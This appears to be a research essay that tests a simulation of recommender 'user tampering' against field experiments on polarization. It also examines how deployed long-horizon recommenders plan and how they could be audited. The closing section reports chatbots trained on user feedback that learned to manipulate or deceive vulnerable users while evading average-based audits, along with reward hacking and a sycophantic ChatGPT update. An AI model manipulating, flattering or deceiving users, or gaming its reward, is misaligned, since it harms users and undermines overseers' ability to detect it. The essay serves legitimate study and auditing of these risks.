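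Bail and colleagues also could not rule out that the Republicans shifted in reaction to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the political elites whose messages the account retweeted. They paid participants to attend to the messages and acknowledge that users might otherwise ignore them, so the experiment does not support the simulation's assumption that even ignored articles polarize people.

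### The search for a backlash

In a larger experiment on Facebook, opposing news made people slightly less hostile to the other party. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy recruited 37,494 American users in early 2018 and randomly offered them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, or none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. The outlets' posts then appeared among the others in their feeds, where they could read or ignore them.

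About two months later, 17,635 participants completed a second survey. The political opinions of those offered liberal outlets and those offered conservative ones differed by 0.005 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Levy also checked whether some people had moved towards the outlets' views and others away from them, which could cancel out in the average, and found no evidence of a backlash.

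Feelings towards the parties did change a little. Subscribing to opposing outlets instead of like-minded ones lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.06 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1 degree on a 100-degree scale. For comparison, that gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees in the United States between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey sample.

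Levy attributes the contrast with Bail and colleagues to the design of the experiments. Opposing politicians and commentators may upset people more than opposing news outlets do. Bail and colleagues also paid their Twitter participants to keep following the account and had them switch off the algorithm that ranked their timeline. On Facebook, a conservative who found MSNBC infuriating could scroll past it. Levy's setting is closer to the simulated feed, where users also receive articles without payment and can ignore them.

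Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tried to create conditions that should produce a backlash. Over twelve days, they paid liberals to read six political articles from Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read six from Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Browsing records show that participants spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article.

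Among the 784 people who completed the final survey, those who had read the articles did not become more extreme than the control group on any of five issues, including immigration and gun control. Strong partisans didn't either. Readers also did not come to dislike the other party more. They became slightly more hostile towards people with opposing views on a few issues, but these effects disappeared once Casas and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Many participants rather liked what they read, and for five of the six outlets, more than half of the written reactions were neutral or positive.

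The survey experiments support the same conclusion. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three large experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and found no backlash even where theory made it most likely. Their main finding was that people moved, on average, in the direction of the information they received, and the eight corrections in the paper's later *Errata* do not change it.

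All of these experiments are short compared with years of using a platform. *No Polarization from Partisan News* (2023) covers a longer period, combining surveys of two groups (303 and 904 people) with 12 months of their browsing records. It reports no polarizing effect of partisan news. But the participants chose their own news, so the study is worse than an experiment at separating the effects of the news from the characteristics of its readers.

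The rule therefore matches the direction in which the Republicans in the Twitter experiment moved. For most people in most settings, opposing views probably have the opposite effect or no real effect. Bail and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that opposing views polarize people everywhere.

### When recommendations are the treatment

Liu and colleagues came closer to the simulated feed by manipulating the recommendations. They built a copy of the YouTube interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total. In three such experiments,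 liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side.

Partisans with balanced recommendations did not become more partisan than those with slanted ones, although the polarization rule predicts that they would, because they saw more content from the opposing side. Most differences in opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, even though the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only clear effect among partisans was the opposite of the prediction and appeared in one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives with *slanted* recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those with balanced ones.

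Moderates in the experiments did move a little, though nothing can change them in the simulation. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. So the simulation leaves out ordinary persuasion, and these experiments provide better evidence for persuasion than for a backlash.

In a fourth experiment, 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

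### What people clicked on

Levy's experiment provides the best evidence on clicks, because 1,835 participants installed a browser extension that recorded the posts they saw and the news sites they visited. Over two weeks, offering people outlets with opposing views added 31 posts from those outlets to their feeds. Visits to the outlets' websites rose by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3. The experiment changed people's feelings slightly but had no effect on their opinions.

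More visits to opposing sites do not by themselves contradict the rule, which concerns clicks on content from people's own side. They may not reflect a change in taste either, since people can click only on posts they see. The average slant of the other news sites people visited is more relevant, and it hardly changed. Under the rule, 31 opposing posts would be more than enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing content from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. If real partisans had reacted like that, their other reading would probably have shifted towards their own side.

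However, average slant is an insensitive measure. Most partisans already read mainly their own side's news, so reading twice as much of it would barely change the average. A better test would use the extension's records to calculate how often people clicked on the like-minded posts they saw, and compare participants who had received the opposing outlets with those who hadn't.

The YouTube experiments provide a rougher test. Liberals and conservatives, whether their recommendations were balanced or slanted, chose videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. The range across these four groups is narrow, so seeing more opposing videos did not noticeably strengthen people's preference for their own side. But each person made only four choices, and viewers often couldn't tell a video's politics from its thumbnail, so a modest effect might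 not have shown up.

Both studies also suggest that unwelcome political content can reduce use of a platform, an effect that the simulation omits. In the gun-control experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that these moderates still leaned liberal and disliked being offered one conservative video after another. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, by contrast, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. Levy's participants also used Facebook somewhat less when offered opposing outlets, though this result is only weakly significant.

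None of these figures measures the chance that a user leaves after a single article. In the simulated feed, a 3% chance would be enough to make polarizing the strong-left user a losing strategy, so even a mild aversion to opposing content could matter.

Facebook's algorithm also did the opposite of what the simulated recommender learned to do. When people subscribed to an opposing outlet, the algorithm showed them fewer of its posts than it did when people subscribed to a like-minded one. Levy points out that the algorithm could have done this without using political slant, because it ranks posts partly by what people have engaged with before. If opposing news makes people spend less time on the platform, filtering it out is also good for business.

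### How large and how fast is the effect?

In the simulation, each opposing article raises a partisan's chance of clicking on their own side's content by 5.5%. These increases compound, so after eleven opposing articles, which is less than half a session, the chance is about 1.8 times as high.

In the Twitter experiment, the offer to follow the account made Republicans more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations in a month. This is roughly the distance between someone in the middle of the group and someone more conservative than 54% of it. The simulated effect is clearly much larger, although the two can't be compared exactly because they are in different units.

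The simulated users polarize much faster than the participants did. At 24 messages a day, participants who followed the account for the month received about 720 messages. If we assume, very generously, that these messages multiplied their chance of clicking on their own side's content by 1.8, as eleven articles do in the simulation, each message would have raised the chance by about 0.08%, a polarization factor of 1.0008. In a session of 30 recommendations, polarizing the strong-left user gains the recommender clicks overall only if the factor exceeds about 1.026.

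With a factor of 1.0008, showing an opposing article would lose 0.3 expected clicks immediately and add only about 0.0003 to each later recommendation of left-wing content. The recommender would need more than 900 such recommendations to recover the loss. Levy's control group saw 266 posts from leading news outlets on their computers in two weeks, and at that rate 900 posts would take about seven weeks. The paper's discount factor of 0.999 would be just high enough for the later clicks to make up for the loss, but only if the session never ended and the change in the user never faded. Bail and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the month, so their experiment can't show whether the shift lasted.

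The first few of the 720 messages could have caused most of the effect, so averaging it evenly over all of them may make the rule look less realistic than it is. But Casas and colleagues found no reliable effect on opinions after six long articles, and Liu and colleagues found no backlash after five videos. If a fast reaction to opposing content were common, at least one of these experiments should have shown some sign of it.

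### Does it matter that the rule is unrealistic?

Evans and Kasirzadeh could reply that they wrote the rule to give a recommender an opportunity to tamper, not to model polarization faithfully. This is a good answer to the charge that the simulated users are unrealistic. The recommender did find a way to earn more reward by changing its users, and that result doesn't depend on what Bail and colleagues found.

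But they also claim that the model's dynamics are "rooted in authentic sociological findings", and they count their attempt to replicate a known cause of opinion shift as part of the study's novelty. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. They summarize the research as showing that a high volume of opposing content can often increase polarization, but in their rule a single article always has an effect. Their simulated users are also supposed to become more partisan gradually, yet a dozen articles take the strong-left user to the limit.

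The average results do not rule out tampering with a minority of users. If one user in fifty reacted strongly to opposing content, an experiment might show no average effect, but a recommender that could recognize those users from their clicks might still increase its reward by provoking them. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they can't exclude a small, highly susceptible group.

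A recommender that tampered with real people would also probably use different content. If people tend to move towards what they see, as the moderates in the YouTube experiments did, a recommender could make partisans more partisan by showing them their own side's content, without losing clicks. It would then not need to show the run of disliked articles that made tampering so easy to spot in the simulation, and its behaviour would look much like ordinary personalization.

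## Do deployed recommenders meet the conditions of the simulation?

No documented recommender meets all the conditions of the simulation. Several companies reward their recommenders for more than the next click, and one system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou optimizes for rewards much further in the future than the simulated recommender did. But these systems have less freedom to experiment than the simulated one, and they would probably gain much less from real partisans.

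Researchers disagree about how common long-run recommenders are. Carroll wrote in a 2023 talk abstract, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, that many recommenders had switched to optimizing long-term engagement with methods such as reinforcement learning. Three years later, De Pasquale and colleagues called such methods largely experimental. Evans and Kasirzadeh name Facebook as a platform that already uses them, but the two Facebook papers they cite describe a general software toolkit and a way to control how often to send things like notifications. Neither is evidence that reinforcement learning was choosing the posts in the news feed.

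The simulated recommender had several advantages:

- Its reward covered a whole session of 30 recommendations, with almost no discounting.
- It could try anything on users who never left and who started every session with their original preferences.
- It could repeat this as often as necessary, for hundreds of thousands of sessions if need be.
- It chose every item the user saw.
- One opposing article changed a partisan enough to repay its cost within the session.

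### How far ahead do they plan?

Meta's system for short videos plans one list at a time. Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, describe how it assembles the roughly ten videos that Instagram Reels or Facebook Video returns for each request. The older system scored every video separately. The new one predicts the response to each video given the videos placed before it, and its most advanced version searches for the list with the highest value of

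c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₁₀v₁₀

where vₜ is the predicted value of the t-th video (mainly a weighted sum of likes, shares, watch time and other responses) and cₜ is the chance that the user gets that far. These chances work like a discount factor. If users continue after each video with probability 0.9, the tenth video counts 39% as much as the first.

The system can choose an early video because it improves the response to later ones, so it could in principle gain from changing the user. But it plans only to the end of the list, which is too short for it to gain from polarizing a simulated partisan. In one-week tests, a version without lookahead increased time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. The advanced version added another 0.69% on Instagram.

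Pinterest built the system whose learning method is closest to the simulation's. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network to maximize saves over a session of video watching. They tested it on 40 million users against a myopic recommender that also optimized for saves. With the Q-network, users watched 8.85% more videos and saved 3.69% more.

Its discount factor was 0.75, so all later rewards together count at most three times as much as an immediate one. To make up for losing 0.3 clicks, a right-wing article would have to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by 0.1. This would require a polarization factor of 1.25, but the simulation's values go up to only 1.10. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) chose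 a discount factor of 0.9 for a music recommender at the Russian company VK, but they tested the recommender only on a public dataset. At 0.9, the polarization factor would have to be about 1.08, which is within the simulated range but above its mean.

Kuaishou's retention system has a far longer horizon. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to shorten the total time between a user's sessions, counting all future sessions. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, not per video, so a session twenty visits from now counts 36% as much as the present one. In the live test, people opened the app 0.45% more often than with a standard tuning method, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. Kuaishou then launched the system fully.

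The newest systems are generative recommenders, which produce a list of items much as a language model produces a sentence. Companies often train them with reinforcement learning, but not necessarily to plan ahead. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), Kuaishou's OneRec generates whole lists and then learns from preferences supplied by a reward model, a separate program that scores recommendations. Matveev and colleagues argue that this aligns the recommender with the reward model without optimizing long-term reward. The gains from reinforcement learning are again modest. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports 0.21% more watch time on Kuaishou and 0.71% more on its Lite app. At the Chinese retailer JD, *GenRec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the improvement in clicks from 8.5% to 9.5%, and JD has fully deployed the version trained this way.

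A recommender trained this way can serve users poorly without changing their preferences. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns of reward hacking, where the recommender finds recommendations that the reward model overrates. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from Kuaishou data, reports that unrestricted reinforcement learning may reduce performance in the long term.

| System | What it maximizes | Horizon and discounting | Reported live gain |
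|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated news feed | Clicks | 30 recommendations, 0.999 each | None (simulation) |
| Meta, Srinivas and colleagues | Predicted engagement | One list of about ten videos, weighted in the advanced version by the chance of reaching each | Time spent up 1.14% and 0.72% without lookahead |
| Pinterest, Ben Ayed and colleagues | Predicted saves | One session, 0.75 per video | Saves up 3.69% |
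| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Faster return to the app, plus immediate engagement | Repeated sessions, 0.95 per session | App openings up 0.45% |
| Kuaishou, *OneRec Technical Report* | A reward model's score | The generated list | Watch time up 0.21% and 0.71% |

### Less room to experiment

Ben Ayed and colleagues had Pinterest's recommender experiment in a simulator because they did not want to degrade the experience of real users. They built the simulator from a model trained on 700 million sessions to predict what a user will do next, including whether they will leave. A recommender trained in this simulator loses reward when it drives users away, unlike the recommender in the simulated news feed.

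A simulator of this type can also make tampering look possible when it isn't. Pinterest's simulator recorded a positive response only if its predicted probability was above a threshold such as 0.5. Suppose we did the same with the five users of the news feed and kept their preferences fixed. An unknown user has a 22% chance of clicking on a right-wing article, so the simulator would record every such article as ignored. Ignoring right-wing articles is evidence of being left-wing. After seven ignored articles, the predicted chance of a click on a left-wing article would rise from 22% to 30%, even though no user's preferences had changed. A recommender trained in this simulator might learn to open with right-wing articles, and would then lose clicks when used with real people. Drawing the responses at random, at the predicted rates, would remove this error.

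Other recommenders learn from logs of what an earlier system showed. Suppose that system gave partisans an opposing article 5% of the time. Fewer than one session in a billion would open with seven in a row, so the logs would contain practically no examples of the strategy that worked in the simulation. The learner has to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one by weighting each logged choice by

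probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

If the new policy showed opposing articles half the time, the weight would be 10 for one article and 10 million for seven. A single session could then outweigh all the others. Matveev and colleagues limit the number of weights they multiply together and note that earlier work kept only one.

Tampering is harder to learn from logged data, but not impossible. Even a learner with a single weight can detect that sessions with one opposing article have more clicks later on. It would then show such articles slightly more often, and the next round of logs would contain more of them. A platform that retrains regularly could reach the full strategy in small steps, provided that each step increased clicks.

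Most of these learners also control only part of the feed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube recommender that learned from logs using REINFORCE. It proposed candidate videos, which other components then re-ranked. In live tests, it changed watch time by less than 1%. At Kwai Brazil, the generative component in *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) supplies the candidates for 57% of what users see, and these also go through further ranking.

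Kuaishou's retention policy experiments on real users, but it affects which videos they see only by setting eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. A video that scores lower than another on all eight predictions can never outrank it. The policy therefore has little scope to show people content they will ignore, which is how the simulated recommender polarized partisans. It could still favour videos that provoke angry comments by raising the weight on comments.

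### Is there enough to gain?

Large platforms have more than enough data to detect small effects. A generous reading of the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues gave a polarization factor of 1.0008. At that value, an opposing article at the start of a session adds about 0.009 later clicks. Detecting this would take roughly 680,000 sessions with the article and the same number without it, a small fraction of the 700 million behind Pinterest's simulator.

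But the article also loses 0.3 immediate clicks, over thirty times what it gains. A recommender with plenty of data would learn more reliably that polarizing people this way reduces total clicks.

The calculation changes with a horizon like Kuaishou's, where a discount factor of 0.95 per session is equivalent to counting about twenty sessions in full. At fifty videos per session, that would be 1,000 videos, and it takes a little over 900 later recommendations before showing the opposing article increases the system's total reward. This assumes that the effect never fades and that the user then watches only videos from their own political side, which hardly anyone does. Still, very small effects can become worth pursuing if they last and the system plans over months. In this respect, the simulation's 30 recommendations are too few to represent the systems that people should worry about most.

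### Swapping one feed algorithm for another

Field experiments that replace a platform's ranking algorithm measure the algorithm's political effects more directly than experiments that assign people particular political content. The results differ between platforms.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement and made opinions more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

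In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank feeds on X without the company's help. They moved hostile partisan posts up or down for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants' feelings towards the other party became about 2 degrees colder on a 100-degree scale when they saw more of these posts, and about 2 degrees warmer when they saw fewer.

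Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but that their issue positions and feelings towards the parties did not change significantly.

The X result is evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but it isn't evidence of tampering. A completely myopic algorithm that promotes conservative posts because they get more clicks today would have the same effect. To show tampering, researchers would have to find that the new opinions made people engage more later, and that the algorithm chose the posts for that reason. The comparison with a chronological feed can't establish either point, because the two feeds differ in far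 more than planning horizon.

The null result on Meta's platforms doesn't rule out tampering. A recommender could increase later engagement by changing habits or tastes that have nothing to do with party politics. The participants had also used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and three months without it might not undo its earlier effects. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithmic feed on shifted some of users' political opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect.

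### Has anyone measured tampering in a live recommender?

No published study appears to have tested whether deployed recommenders act on their incentives to manipulate users. Carroll listed this as an open question in 2023, and the platform papers since then report engagement and retention, not changes in what people want.

Ben Ayed and colleagues compared a long-run recommender with a myopic one on real Pinterest users. This is half of the four-way comparison that would isolate a tampering incentive in a simulation. They found no change in diversity or fairness, but did not report whether the long-run recommender had altered users' tastes. A simple follow-up could test this by giving both groups the same recommender afterwards and checking whether they still responded differently.

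In Kuaishou's live test, the gains in retention grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100. A recommender that was gradually making people more attached to the app might produce roughly this pattern, but so would a policy that was still improving, which is how Cai and colleagues interpret it.

In the nearest documented case, Pinterest's engineers deliberately gave extra weight to images that a user engages with outside the user's known interests, in addition to rewarding longer sessions. Wang and colleagues explain that retention depends partly on helping people find new uses for the platform. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. If the images create new interests, Pinterest is influencing preferences as a means to later engagement, as in the example of the singer's new fans. If they only reveal interests that people already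 had, Pinterest is just learning more about its users. The published figures fit either explanation, and most users would probably not mind either one.

### What an auditor would need

Records of what people saw and clicked on would not be enough. An auditor would also need:

- the recommender's reward, its discount factor and a description of which other components affect the feed;
- the items it could have shown each time, and the probability with which it chose each one (companies often have to estimate these probabilities, which biases the results);
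- its estimates of both the immediate response and the long-run value of each item;
- histories of individual users over months, including when they left, with some randomly chosen recommendations among them.

In a system like Pinterest's, an auditor could use the two estimates to find suspicious items, which are those with a low predicted response now but a high long-run value for a particular user. The auditor could then use the random recommendations to test whether these items change how people respond later. The test needs randomization because nobody can switch off the effect of articles on real people, as a researcher can in the simulation by setting the polarization factor to 1.

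At Meta, Srinivas and colleagues recorded the lists that the old and new systems produced from identical inputs for 13,197 requests. An auditor could do the same with a long-run recommender and an otherwise identical myopic version to see which choices come from planning ahead, without showing anyone a second feed.

The differences would still need careful interpretation, because they can arise without any plan to change users' tastes. Meta's new lists contained 6.2% less content from familiar creators and 1.7% less on topics that matched users' known interests. This version of the system chose one video at a time with no lookahead, so such a plan can't explain the shift. A more likely reason is that people respond better to a varied list.

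Companies could also check a recommender for problems before launch. In the slides for their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose using data from several existing recommenders to model how preferences change, then estimating from that model how a new recommender would affect the same group of users. The estimate would be little more than a guess unless the data included choices similar to the new recommender's.

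### Chatbots trained on user feedback

The closest result from another kind of system comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language-model chatbots to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so an audit based on averages could easily miss the problem. Further safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. This is not quite user tampering, because the chatbots exploited weaknesses that users already had. In a related failure in a real product, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company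 later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.
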